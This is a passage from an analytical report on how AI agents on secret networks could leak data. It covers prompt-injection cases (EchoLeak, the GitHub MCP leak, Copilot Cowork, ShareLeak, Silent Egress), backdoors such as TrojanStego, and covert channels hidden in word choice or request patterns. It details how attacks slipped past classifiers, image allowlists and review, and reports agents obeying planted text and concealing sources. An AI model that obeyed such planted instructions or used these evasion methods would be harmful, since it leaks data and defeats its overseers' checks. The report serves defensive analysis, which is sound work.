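| Malicious insider | The user | Requests with no work purpose, copies on personal devices, contact with the recipient |
| Malware | Code on the machine | A program that sends the data even when no model is running |
| Agent's own error | Nobody | No hostile text in the window, and similar leaks when the agent repeats the task |
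| Backdoor | The model's training | Leaks that continue with clean documents and stop when investigators install a trusted copy of the model |

A replay is the most direct test for a hijacking. Investigators restore the agent's context window as it was just before the leak, block outgoing messages, and run the agent many times, because a model's output varies even on the same input. Then they remove the suspicious text and run the agent again.

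If the agent leaks in a share *p* of the runs with the text and a share *q* of the runs without it, the chance that the text caused the original leak is (*p* − *q*)/*p*, assuming that the text never prevents a leak that would have happened anyway. With 40 leaks in 100 runs with the text and 2 in 100 without it, that chance is 95%. With 30 leaks in 100 runs without it, the chance falls to 25%, and the agent's own unreliability becomes the more likely explanation.

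A backdoor could make this test misleading. In Back-Reveal, the trigger is a set of ordinary words that a harmless article might contain. If investigators removed the article, the leaks would stop, and they might wrongly conclude that its author had attacked them. They would need to repeat the replay on a trusted copy of the model, where planted instructions should often still work but a trigger should not.

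All of this requires a saved record of the window's full contents, the exact version of the model and every tool call. On a classified network, that record contains material from every file the agent read, so under the label rule it needs the label *W*, and only people cleared for all of those files may examine it.

### The contractor's agent on NIPRNet

The closest public case to this kind of leak involves the Accenture contractor's personal coding agent, which allegedly sent credentials and a network map from NIPRNet to an outside website. Accenture says the allegations are without merit, the system was unclassified, and there is no public evidence of prompt injection.

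Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, gives more of what WIRED's unnamed sources described. The contractor gave the agent their own login details so that it could write code and set up cloud servers, which let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent also needed internet access to do its work, so it had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Several intelligence agencies use the system.

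These facts fit either a hijacking or an error by the agent. An attacker could have used the website's known flaw to steer the agent, and would want login details and a network map. But an agent also handles this information when it sets up servers, and it might have included it in a request to a service it was using for the job, without any outside prompting. In that case, the cause would be the agent's error and the contractor's decision to give it so much access. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the contractor meant to leak anything.

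The times and contents of the agent's web requests would quickly show whether text on the website could have hijacked it. If the agent's first request to the site already contained the credentials, the agent had not yet read anything there, so the site's text could not have caused the leak, though text from another page still could have. Because the contractor used a personal account, the best record of the agent's context window may be with Anthropic or on the contractor's own computer, and neither Accenture nor the Pentagon would automatically have a copy.

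It isn't certain that the leak happened. TechRadar's *It's 100 percent a national security threat* says the loss of the login credentials was confirmed, but Constantin and The Vanguard USA say the agent "appears" to have sent them. The weaker wording is safer, since all three rely on the same WIRED report. Accenture hasn't identified who investigated. According to IBTimes UK, the company also hasn't clarified whether it denies that the contractor connected the agent and that the agent sent the data, or only denies wrongdoing.

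WIRED's sources say that Accenture did not initially report the incident to the government. Contractors have 72 hours to report an incident, but IBTimes UK says nobody has publicly established whether that rule applied. If the sources are right, the delay could also have made the cause harder to find, because companies delete logs on a schedule. The credentials had to be changed whatever the cause, but the cause determines who else was at risk. An instruction planted on the website could have hijacked any other coding agent that read it, whereas a mistake by one agent would concern only this system and others set up like it.

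### How often agents obey planted text

The NIPRNet case doesn't provide a success rate, and even a confirmed hijacking wouldn't, because nobody counts the failed attempts. Researchers instead measure success rates in simulations. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of attack that matters most here, in which an agent collects private data during a legitimate job and reads planted instructions to send that data to a stranger.

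The researchers used the banking section of AgentDojo, a 2024 collection of simulated jobs for AI agents. The agent has 11 tools and works for a fictional customer, who might ask it to pay a bill or summarise a statement. The researchers planted a request in the data the agent reads, written as if it came from the customer, to email certain personal details to an outside address. They wrote four versions of this request and tried each with 16 customer tasks on six models. They counted an attack as successful if the agent sent any sensitive data.

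Most models leaked in about 20% of the tests. Llama-4, the newest of the six, leaked in 40%. The rate depended heavily on what the message asked for:

- A request for the account balance and address, without the password, succeeded 93% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% with Llama-4.
- A request for only the password failed every time, except with Llama-4.
- A request for the password and one other detail often got the other detail. Only two models also gave up the password, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 18.75% of tests and Llama-4 in 12.5%.

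Those last percentages represent three and two successes out of 16 tasks. With so few tasks, a rate of zero is weak evidence. If the tasks were independent draws, a model that leaks the password 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of no leaks in 16 tries.

Alizadeh and colleagues think the models protected passwords because developers had trained them to be careful with obviously sensitive data. It is unclear what this implies for classified files. Developers could train a model to be as careful with a paragraph marked secret as it is with a password. But most of the useful material on a secret network is marked secret, and an agent that refused to handle it would be useless to an analyst. A sentence about a port official also has no word as conspicuous as "password" to signal that it is sensitive.

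The researchers then wrote 32 more tasks and tested all 48 on GPT-4o, where attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. Success rates were higher for tasks involving account information, authorisation and security alerts, and lower for tasks such as making payments. They conclude that attacks work best when the planted request resembles the agent's real job. This puts the port analyst at risk, because a request to leak data resembles the agent's job of finding information and putting it in messages to other people.

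Small changes of wording also altered the success rate. It was 12.7% when the message addressed "the model" and "the user", 16.8% when it used the right names for both, and 11.1% when it got one of the names wrong. A foreign intelligence service might not know which analyst will open its article, but it would have a better idea of the model, because the Pentagon has announced which companies supply its AI.

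For a secret network, these results estimate only *P*(followed), one factor in the product for the port example. The researchers placed the hostile text where the agent would read it, and they assumed an attacker who knew how the agent retrieved its data. Under attack, most models' completion rates on the customer's tasks fell by 15 to 50 percentage points. That drop could expose an attacker, because an analyst whose agent returned a poor summary might look into why.

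### Whether newer models resist better

All six models are now old, and developers have since worked hard on the problem. Alizadeh and colleagues list earlier experiments in which researchers trained the model itself to ignore planted instructions. One method, Jatmo, cut the success rate of direct attacks from 87% to below 0.5%, and another, StruQ, brought it under 2%. Developers can use similar training for every new model. In August 2026, Anthropic claimed to have largely solved prompt injection for its coding agent. Willison wants others to confirm the claim, which, if true, would be the result one would hope for after several years of such work.

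The banking results show no steady improvement from older models to newer ones. Llama-4 did worst overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more likely than its predecessors in the test to send the balance and address. A possible reason is that weak agents often fail to carry out the attacker's request, just as they fail at the user's. More competent models are also better able to do what a planted message asks, so they need better resistance to make up for this. But six models from several companies are too few to establish a trend, and Llama-4's lack of built-in support for calling tools may have affected its results.

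Low rates can also reflect easy tests. A developer who trains a model to resist a known set of messages and then tests it on similar ones will report a low figure, but an attacker who studies that model will write different messages. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes stronger attacks, adapted to the defence they face, that get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Alizadeh and colleagues used four well-known wordings and gained only 2.5 percentage points by choosing the best one for each task, so they barely explored what a determined attacker could do.

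Because of this, the 20% average probably overstates how often a crude message would hijack a current model, and it may understate how often a foreign intelligence service could succeed after months of practice. Neither that average nor Anthropic's claim shows how often hijacking would work on the models on classified networks. The Pentagon would have to measure that with its own agents, tools and documents.

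### Three hundred planted documents

Even a very low success rate may not be reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 300 planted documents, this is about 95%. An adversary who published six articles a week would reach 300 in less than a year.

To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs roughly three divided by the success rate in attempts. That is 14 attempts at the banking study's 20% rate, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. Each time the model becomes ten times harder to hijack, the attacker needs about ten times as many documents. A government could easily publish 3,000 articles, especially if it used language models to write them.

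This calculation assumes an agent reads every document. If staff copy up and agents retrieve only one planted article in ten, 300 articles produce 30 readings, and the chance of at least one success drops to 26%.

The assumption that attempts are independent is stronger, because a model that resists one message will often resist similar ones. In the banking tests, most models refused every request that asked only for the password, so repeating the same request 300 times might have failed every time.

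Suppose a given method never hijacks half of all possible agents and hijacks the other half 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%. An adversary facing one agent, without knowing which half it belongs to, has about a 50% chance of success after 300 attempts instead of 95%. If the method always hijacks 1% of agents and never hijacks the rest, his chance is 1% whether he makes one attempt or 300. When the rate varies between agents and the average stays the same, repeated attempts against one agent are never more likely to succeed than the independent formula implies, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is a convex function of *p*.

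Zhang and Pei also treat each turn as an independent attempt when they estimate how much a backdoored model would leak over a long conversation. They call the result an upper bound, partly because a real user may change the subject or stop answering.

An attacker can make his attempts less dependent on each other by varying them. Three hundred articles on different subjects, worded differently, would reach different analysts and perhaps different models. If he practises on a commercial copy of the model first, his later attempts may also be better than his earlier ones, which the formula does not account for.

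Defenders can also learn from failed attempts, because each one leaves hostile text in a government library, and a person who finds one such article can search for others like it. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and *d* of detection, and detection ends the campaign, an attacker with unlimited attempts has a *p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*) chance of ever succeeding. That is about 50% if *p* and *d* are both 1%, and about 20% if *p* is 1% and *d* is 4%.

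## Leaks through rendered links, tool calls and outgoing messages

A hijacked agent that has found the secret report still has to put the contents where the adversary can read them. In the civilian cases that researchers have published, agents mostly did this by putting the data in a web address that the chat window then loaded, in a request to one of their tools, or in a message they sent. Each time, the agent used a feature that its developers had built on purpose.

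### Links and images in the agent's answer

Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images that the chat window turns into a formatted page. To show an image, the window requests it from a server by its web address. The address can contain extra text after the server's name, and whoever runs the server can log the whole address. If a hijacked assistant includes an image whose address contains a sentence from a private email, the window sends that sentence to the server as soon as it displays the answer. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

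Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail, files and chats, has had this weakness more than once. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that came to light in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon fixed a similar problem in Amazon Q, its assistant for businesses, by no longer displaying links.

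EchoLeak, an attack that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025, could leak data without the user clicking anything. Their colleague Ravia (2025) explained how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included an image whose address contained the most sensitive information in the context window. When the employee's browser requested the image, it sent that information to the attacker.

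The attack had to get past four of Microsoft's protections:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them.
- The browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and ran a preview service that would fetch any address a visitor supplied, including the attacker's.
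- Copilot normally names the sources it used. The email told its recipient not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

The email also had to turn up in Copilot's search. Ravia's team made it very long, with sections on several common office subjects, such as leave and staff onboarding, so that it would match many questions. An adversary could write an article for the port analyst's library in the same way, which would raise *P*(retrieved) without the need to publish more documents.

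Ravia called this kind of attack an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company made the model use data from inside it. He compared the model to a program that has higher privileges than the person who runs it, an idea close to Hardy's confused deputy.

The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and said nobody had exploited it. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe changes that strip the overlooked kind of link, and embedded images, from incoming external text, as well as new options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. They call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to steal data from a product in real use, though only researchers are known to have carried it out.

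A year later, Copilot had a similar flaw. Varonis (2026), a data security company, described SearchLeak, an attack that began when a user clicked a link whose address contained instructions for Copilot's search tool. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), the link pointed to a genuine Microsoft site, so security filters would struggle to spot it, and Microsoft's own image search passed on the stolen data. Microsoft fixed this flaw on its servers too.

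Willison recounts that the list of approved image sites at Salesforce, which sells customer databases, still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers registered the domain and received data about sales prospects. In all three cases, the browser contacted only approved sites, and the data left through one of them.

### Data inside a tool call

When an agent calls a tool, it supplies arguments, such as the words to search for or the text to save. Whoever runs the tool receives those arguments, so a request can leak data even if the tool returns nothing. In Raghuram's attack on Notion, the agent put customers' names and revenue into a web address and passed it to Notion's search tool. The tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so the request went to the attacker's server. Willison suggested that Notion make the tool accept only search terms.

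Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents a leak through GitHub, a site where programmers store code in projects called repositories. GitHub offers a connector for AI agents based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The researchers set up a GitHub user with one public repository and several private ones. They filed a report on the public repository, as any GitHub user can, and included instructions for AI agents in the report.

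They then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open reports. The agent read the planted one, opened the private repositories and proposed a change to the public one. Anyone on the internet could read the proposed change, which included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude's desktop application asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

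GitHub couldn't fix this by correcting its connector, because the connector had worked as designed. Invariant recommends letting an agent open only one repository per session, and sells software that enforces such rules. An agent that has read a hostile report on a public repository then can't open private code. But the rule also blocks legitimate jobs that involve two repositories. A looser rule, similar to Bell and LaPadula's, would let the agent read any number of repositories but stop it writing to a public one once it had opened a private one. This rule would depend on every repository being labelled correctly.

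Some developers limit the sites that a tool may contact. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only a short list of sites, but the list included the Anthropic service where customers upload files. The list did not restrict whose account the agent could use there. In January 2026, Willison described how researchers at PromptArmor used an attacker's account key to make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account, where the attacker could download them.

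An agent can also leak information through which requests it chooses to make. At the time of Ayush Paul's attack, Anthropic's web-reading tool could open only addresses from the user, from search results and from pages it had already read. This restriction was meant to stop an attacker from having the agent write private data into a new address. Paul's site offered the agent a series of links, and the ones it followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links it finds on pages.

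### Email, chat and shared documents

An agent with an email account can send data straight to the attacker. In 2025, the security company Zenity tested this on a copy of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an email with planted instructions made the agent reply to the attacker with customer data. The article treats most security companies' reports as hype but calls this one sobering.

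Zenity said in an account for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that Microsoft fixed the flaw within two months. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that now recognised Zenity's own messages. The EchoLeak attack had already got past another Microsoft classifier through changes in wording.

ShareLeak, a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, let an outsider plant instructions in a form on a company's website. The news site Claw Times reports that the agent then emailed out company data even though a safety check had flagged the request. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.5 and lists no known exploitation. Salesforce responded to a related flaw in its own product by requiring a person to confirm the emails its agents send, unless the customer turns this requirement off.

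PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a 2026 attack that got round such a confirmation rule because Copilot Cowork could message its own user without approval. The user uploads a tampered skill file, which is a set of reusable instructions for the agent. Only 5 of its 81 lines are malicious. When the user asks for a recap of the week's work, the agent collects links that let anyone download the user's files. It then sends the user a Teams message containing images, with the links hidden in the images' addresses. When the user opens the message, Teams requests the images, and the attacker gets the links and can download the files.

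The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The sample is small, but if the true success rate were below 55%, five successes in a row would happen less than about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger of the models tested, leaked more files because it searched more thoroughly for recent work. The activity log that Cowork shows the user did not include the contents of the Teams message.

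PromptArmor, which sells security services, attributes the problem to how Microsoft designed Cowork. It advises companies to reduce what each employee can open and to block downloads of sensitive files. But blocking downloads also stops staff from printing those files or opening them in Word.

### The Silent Egress experiment

Most of these reports describe a successful demonstration, which shows that a route exists but not how often an agent will use it or whether anyone would notice. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The researchers, who work at eBay, built a simple assistant around Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The assistant could make web requests and automatically fetched any page the user mentioned.

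In every run, the user simply asked for a summary of a page. The researchers had placed a secret key in the assistant's context window, and the page contained an instruction to send the key to a server they controlled. They varied three aspects of the attack:

- The instruction was in the page's title, its description for search engines, its main text or the wording of a link.
- The assistant reached the page directly or through up to three redirects.
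- The instruction asked for the key in one request, or in four pieces sent separately.

This makes 16 combinations, and the researchers ran each 30 times, for 480 runs. They ran everything on their own machines with invented data.

The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), which the researchers give as about 89% in their summary. It never did so in 120 further runs with harmless pages. When the instruction asked for the whole key at once, the attack succeeded in 238 of 240 runs, and the position of the instruction and the redirects made little difference.

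In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's visible answer was harmless and the key leaked only through the web request. A check on the answer would have missed these leaks, and a user reading the summary would have had no reason to suspect them.

Splitting the key made attacks fail more often, probably because a small model often loses track of instructions with several steps. The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 185 of the 240 runs with a split key (77%). But the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26.3% of the split runs, compared with 96.7% of the others. Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting could defeat a filter that examines one request at a time.

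Their figures for this are questionable. Part of the drop comes from split attacks that sent nothing. They report that sensitive data appeared within the first three requests in only 15.8% of the split runs. That is impossible under their definition, since any run that counts for the first request must also count for the first three. They give no figure for how often all four pieces arrived, so the results don't show how often an attacker could have rebuilt the key.

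The researchers then tested defences on a single version of the attack, with the instruction in the page's main text and the whole key in one request. They ran each defence 30 times:

| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions from web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
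| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted sites | 100% | 0% |
| Blocking suspicious addresses and redirects | 83.3% | 0% |
| Blocking addresses with words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Blocking long values that look random | 0% | 0% |
| All of them | 0% | 0% |

The list of permitted sites gives the clearest result. The model tried to leak the key every time, and software outside the model blocked every attempt, so the defence didn't depend on the model recognising the attack. Blocking suspicious addresses also worked, but the software identified them by features such as the words "steal" and "leak", which an attacker can avoid.

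The results for the two filters that inspect the contents of a request are harder to interpret. Filters that act only after the model has written its request should not change how often it tries, yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such requests when monitoring is active, but they don't explain how it would detect the monitoring. The key they use as an example has only about 3.8 bits of randomness per character, below one filter's threshold of 4, so that filter should have let it through.

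In any case, these filters look for things like passwords and keys, which the detail about the port doesn't resemble.

Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple instructions, but they also say the setup favours the attacker. The second description seems more accurate for an agent on a secret network. They tested one small model with a minimal system prompt and gave it the secret at the start. The port analyst's agent would have to obey the planted text, search the secret reports, choose a useful detail and send it, and it could fail at any of these steps.

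The researchers argue that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better and use tools more reliably. PromptArmor's result with Opus 4.7 fits this argument, but a more recent test does not. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios against its newest models in Claude Code, with a feature that screens the agent's actions. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If repeated attempts at one scenario tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 independent tests than to 720, and the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%.

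The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would leak. The 95% figure may be more useful for secret networks, because it concerns where the evidence of a leak appears. A better model might obey planted text less often, but when it did obey, a check on its visible answer could still miss the leak.

### The same routes on a closed network

No one has publicly tested these routes on a classified network, so this part is inference from the civilian cases. Isolation from the internet works much like a strict list of permitted sites. But Lan and colleagues' list also permitted an internal company server, so it would not have stopped the agent from sending data there. They tested the list only against an attacker's server that was not on it. On a secret network, the internal destinations that matter are those that count as outside under the label rule.

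**Links and images.** An image request to an outside website would fail, but any secret text the agent put in the web address could still end up in a log. Before contacting a server, a computer normally sends the server's name to a name server, which translates it into a numerical address. The name server may record the name even if it can't translate it, and a web proxy, which passes on requests for other machines, may record the full web address.

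Administrators and security staff read these logs, and some of them may not have access to the compartment the text came from. Lan and colleagues did not test leaks through name servers.

Internal services that fetch addresses for users, as the Teams preview service did in EchoLeak, could let the agent reach servers that it can't contact directly. Ravia published Copilot's list of approved image sites, which includes an address under ic.gov, the domain of the US intelligence agencies. He doesn't explain the address. It may mean that Microsoft uses one list for several versions of its cloud, but it doesn't show that Copilot runs on a classified version.

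An image can also load later, on a different network. Copilot Cowork's messages leaked data only when the user opened them. If an agent on a secret network puts an image from an outside server in a report, the image may load when someone opens the report after it has moved to a network with internet access. A guard that removes links and outside images would prevent this.

**Tool calls.** A search query writes data as well as reading it, because it puts the agent's words on the system that receives it. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, an agent that has read a secret report therefore shouldn't be able to send a free-text query to a less secret database. For example, if an agent searches a partner government's database for the name of an American source, the partner's administrators may find that name in their query log, even if the search returns nothing.

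A leak much like the GitHub one could also happen on a secret network. In a database that two programmes share, a hijacked agent could copy a detail from a restricted record into a general one. It would need no unusual tool, and the database would log the change as an ordinary edit by an authorised user. Invariant's rule could be adapted to limit an agent to one compartment per session, but much analysis involves comparing reports from several compartments.

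**Messages.** Internal email is probably the leak channel most likely to keep working on an isolated network, because it doesn't need an internet connection. The attacker might not need to know any addresses, because the agent can look up a distribution list that includes people outside the compartment.

The Zenity attack could work across a link to a coalition network. If an agent reads email from partners and can reply without approval, an attacker with a hijacked account on the partner's side could send it instructions. The reply would go to a correspondent the analyst already knows, so a guard might not flag it. Requiring a person to approve every message leaving the domain would help.

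**Files for release.** Unlike the other three, a release queue exists to move data to a lower network. A hijacked agent could therefore leak a secret detail by adding it to a file in the queue, without finding a flaw or a careless list of recipients. But the file would still have to pass the people and software that check releases, whereas a database query might not be checked by either.

### The analyst's agent without the internet

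The port analyst's agent has no email tool, but it could try the other routes. If it added an image from the adversary's website to its answer, the image wouldn't load. An internal log might record the image's address, but the adversary would probably never see it.

The open-source library is a less obvious route for a leak. The agent could include a detail from the secret report in a search for news articles, and the library would log the search. The report is for American readers only, so this would be a leak only if someone who isn't American could read the log, which might happen if an ally helped to run the library.

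The log could also leave the classified network. The staff who copy articles up from the internet might want to know what analysts are searching for, so they can bring in more of it. If they received a list of recent searches on the unclassified network, the detail would go down with it, in an ordinary administrative file that nobody thought of as a release.

The adversary could not easily rely on either of these, because he would have to know how the library handled its logs and have access to one. The weekly summary is more promising for him because it leaves the network on a regular schedule and he may know who receives it.

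The analyst has an advantage over the user in the Silent Egress experiment, because her agent has to put the detail in a summary that she reads before approving it, not in a web request that she never sees. The attacker could respond by spreading the detail over several weekly summaries, so that she would have to remember the earlier ones to notice the leak. Splitting the key cut the success rate of Lan and colleagues' attacks, but a more capable model might lose fewer of the pieces.

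## Covert channels in an agent's ordinary output

The port analyst can stop a leak only if she notices something in the draft that shouldn't leave the network. A hijacked agent might write a summary that states nothing secret and encode the secret detail in features she has no reason to check, such as which of several equally good words it used. The summary would read normally and go to readers who are entitled to it. In the leaks through links, tool calls and emails, by contrast, the stolen data was usually visible to anyone who looked at the right request or message.

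### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. The customer can tell from wrong results that a program has done its job badly, but there is generally no sign when it leaks data.

He listed ways in which a service might leak:

- It remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next calls it.
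- It writes the data to a file that its owner can read, or sends its owner a message.
- It encodes the data in the bill for its work, which its owner has to see.
- It opens and closes files in a pattern that its owner's program can detect.
- It varies how heavily it uses the computer, and a program running at the same time measures the effect.

He sorted these into three classes. Storage channels use files or memory that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are supposed to carry information to the owner. Covert channels, such as the load on the computer, are "not intended for information transfer at all".

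The analyst's weekly summary is like the bill, because the agent is supposed to produce it and outsiders are supposed to receive it. In Lampson's terms, hiding data in the summary would misuse a legitimate channel. Later writers usually call this a covert channel too, because the summary's wording was not meant to carry a second message.

Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could reduce the hidden information to a few bits or tens of bits. To remove it completely, he proposed that the customer determine everything the service sends through such a channel. The customer would work out the bill himself from published prices, and the service could only accept or refuse the job. This works for a bill because its contents are predictable. The analyst can't predict her summary in the same way, because she needs the agent to work out what it should say. Where full control is impractical,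 Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting how much information can get through.

### Hidden content and patterns

The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for secure computers, includes a section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which divides them into two types. In a storage channel, one process writes to some location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process changes how it uses the system so that another can detect a difference in response time.

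*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) distinguishes between data hidden inside an agent's messages and data hidden in how the agent sends them. Alfredo Metere's company, Enclawed, builds software for running AI agents. Inside a message, an agent can hide data using invisible characters, identical-looking letters from another alphabet, extra spaces, choices between synonyms or tiny changes to the colours of an image. It can also hide data in the size, number, order and timing of its messages.

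The two divisions overlap. Word choice in a saved report is a storage channel, and the gap between two emails is a timing channel. But a pattern of messages can carry data even if every message is blank, so checking their contents would not find it.

### Channel capacity

Channel capacity is the most information that a channel can carry, in bits per message or per second. If a sender can choose among *k* messages that the receiver can always tell apart, each message carries log₂ *k* bits. For example, with eight possible messages, each one carries three bits.

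Errors reduce the amount of information a covert channel can carry. If the receiver misreads a share *e* of the bits at random, each transmitted bit carries 1 − *H*(*e*) bits of information, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). With 10% of the bits wrong, that is about 0.53 bits. With half of them wrong, the receiver is guessing and learns nothing.

The Orange Book judges channels by their rate:

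- More than 100 bits per second is "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.
- Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, because removing such slow channels could slow the computer down for everybody.
- A system should, where possible, be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

These limits allow serious leaks. At 1 bit per second, an agent could leak a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes and a 30,000-bit document, about 600 words of plain text, in a little over eight hours.

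Thresholds in bits per second also fit an agent's messages badly. A weekly summary with 32 hidden bits averages about 0.00005 bits per second, roughly 1/1,900 of the rate above which the Orange Book recommends auditing. For an agent that releases documents, the number of hidden bits per document and the number of documents are more useful measures.

### Why language models add capacity

An ordinary program that reports a ship's position in a fixed format can vary its output very little. A language model, by contrast, writes free text, often many messages a day, and almost every sentence has several acceptable versions. If a summary has 40 places where either of two wordings would do, the choices between them can carry 40 bits of hidden data. The analyst sees only one version of the summary and has nothing to compare it with.

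Steganography is hiding a message so that nobody knows it exists. In a well-known illustration, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. They can keep writing only if the letters look innocent, so they hide the plan in the wording.

Language models have made it much easier to hide messages well in ordinary text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The choice of token can carry one hidden bit when two tokens are equally likely, and almost nothing when one token is almost certain. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports a method that uses nearly all of this capacity without changing the token probabilities, so the text is statistically indistinguishable from the model's normal output.

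*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) claims a higher capacity in its title. If a one-page summary could conceal another page, the figure of 32 bits per summary would be far too low.

These methods need more control than a hijacker has. The sender uses the model's word probabilities to choose each token, but a planted article can only add text to the agent's context window and can't change the software that picks the tokens. The receiver also typically needs the same model, the same prompt and a shared key to recover the message.

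### How reliably models hide data in text

In *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025), the attacker gains control of the model's output by training the model. The researchers trained two open eight-billion-parameter models to take a short secret from the prompt and hide it in the wording of their answers. An attacker could publish such a model, wait for a company to use it on private documents, and recover the secrets from text the company publishes.

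Each secret was four lowercase letters, which took up 32 bits but held just under 19 bits of information, because there are only 456,976 possible combinations. The attacker recovered the exact secret from a single answer 78% to 87% of the time when the models had been trained on that type of prompt, and 52% to 60% of the time when they had not. Combining three answers that hid the same secret raised the rate to at least 97%.

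The method also had weaknesses that matter for a leak through a reviewed document:

- When the secrets were 40 to 64 bits long, only 80% to 89% of the bits came out right, so the attacker would rarely recover a whole secret.
- When the researchers surrounded the secret with a long passage of other text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%.
- Readers who knew that some answers were altered picked them out 79% to 91% of the time, partly because of odd spelling and capital letters.
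- Paraphrasing the answer is an effective defence, because the attacker needs the exact words.

Meier and colleagues still conclude that the models can evade human detection, reasoning that ordinary users would not be looking for hidden messages. That assumption is reasonable for a company's press releases, but reviewers of classified material might be trained to spot them.

*TrojanStego* is a backdoor, and it would be as hard to get onto a secret network as Back-Reveal. Prompt injection gives an attacker less control. According to *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026), prompt-based methods tend to encode data inconsistently and make it hard to decode, and rewording or reformatting the text can destroy the message. The paper recommends controlling the choice of tokens directly, which a hijacker can't do.

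*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 ways to hide messages in text and 60 ways to detect them. Most of the methods that generate new text can use large language models, but only five of the detection methods can, so defenders have fewer tools suited to current text than attackers do. The survey also lists practical obstacles for the attacker. The message can be garbled if the same model computes slightly different probabilities on different machines, or if the receiver's software divides the text into different tokens. The researchers relied on published results and did not rerun the experiments.

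None of this work measures how often a current commercial model would obey a planted instruction to hide data in its prose. The newest models may hide data better than a small trained model, or they may refuse. An agent that can run code could also use a program to do the encoding.

### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent can also leak information through its actions. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could learn what an agent was working on from its visits alone. The attacker places a link to a site he controls in a page that the agent reads. The site offers references on different subjects, and the agent opens the one that suits its task. The request contains no private data, but the choice shows what the agent is working on.

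In the first experiment, the agent had four references to choose from, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. The researchers compared six ways of reading its choice:

| What the website observed | Trials with a usable signal | Correct, when there was a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Which page the agent opened | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Whether it made a request at all | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| How many requests it made | 90.2% | 73.5% |
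| The order in which it opened pages | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much data it fetched | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| How long it waited | 87.3% | 58.6% |

A choice between four pages can carry at most two bits. If the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers, the agent's choice of page carried about 1.6 bits and its timing about 0.4. Timing did badly because network delays vary for other reasons, and the size method required agents to fetch part of a page, which few did.

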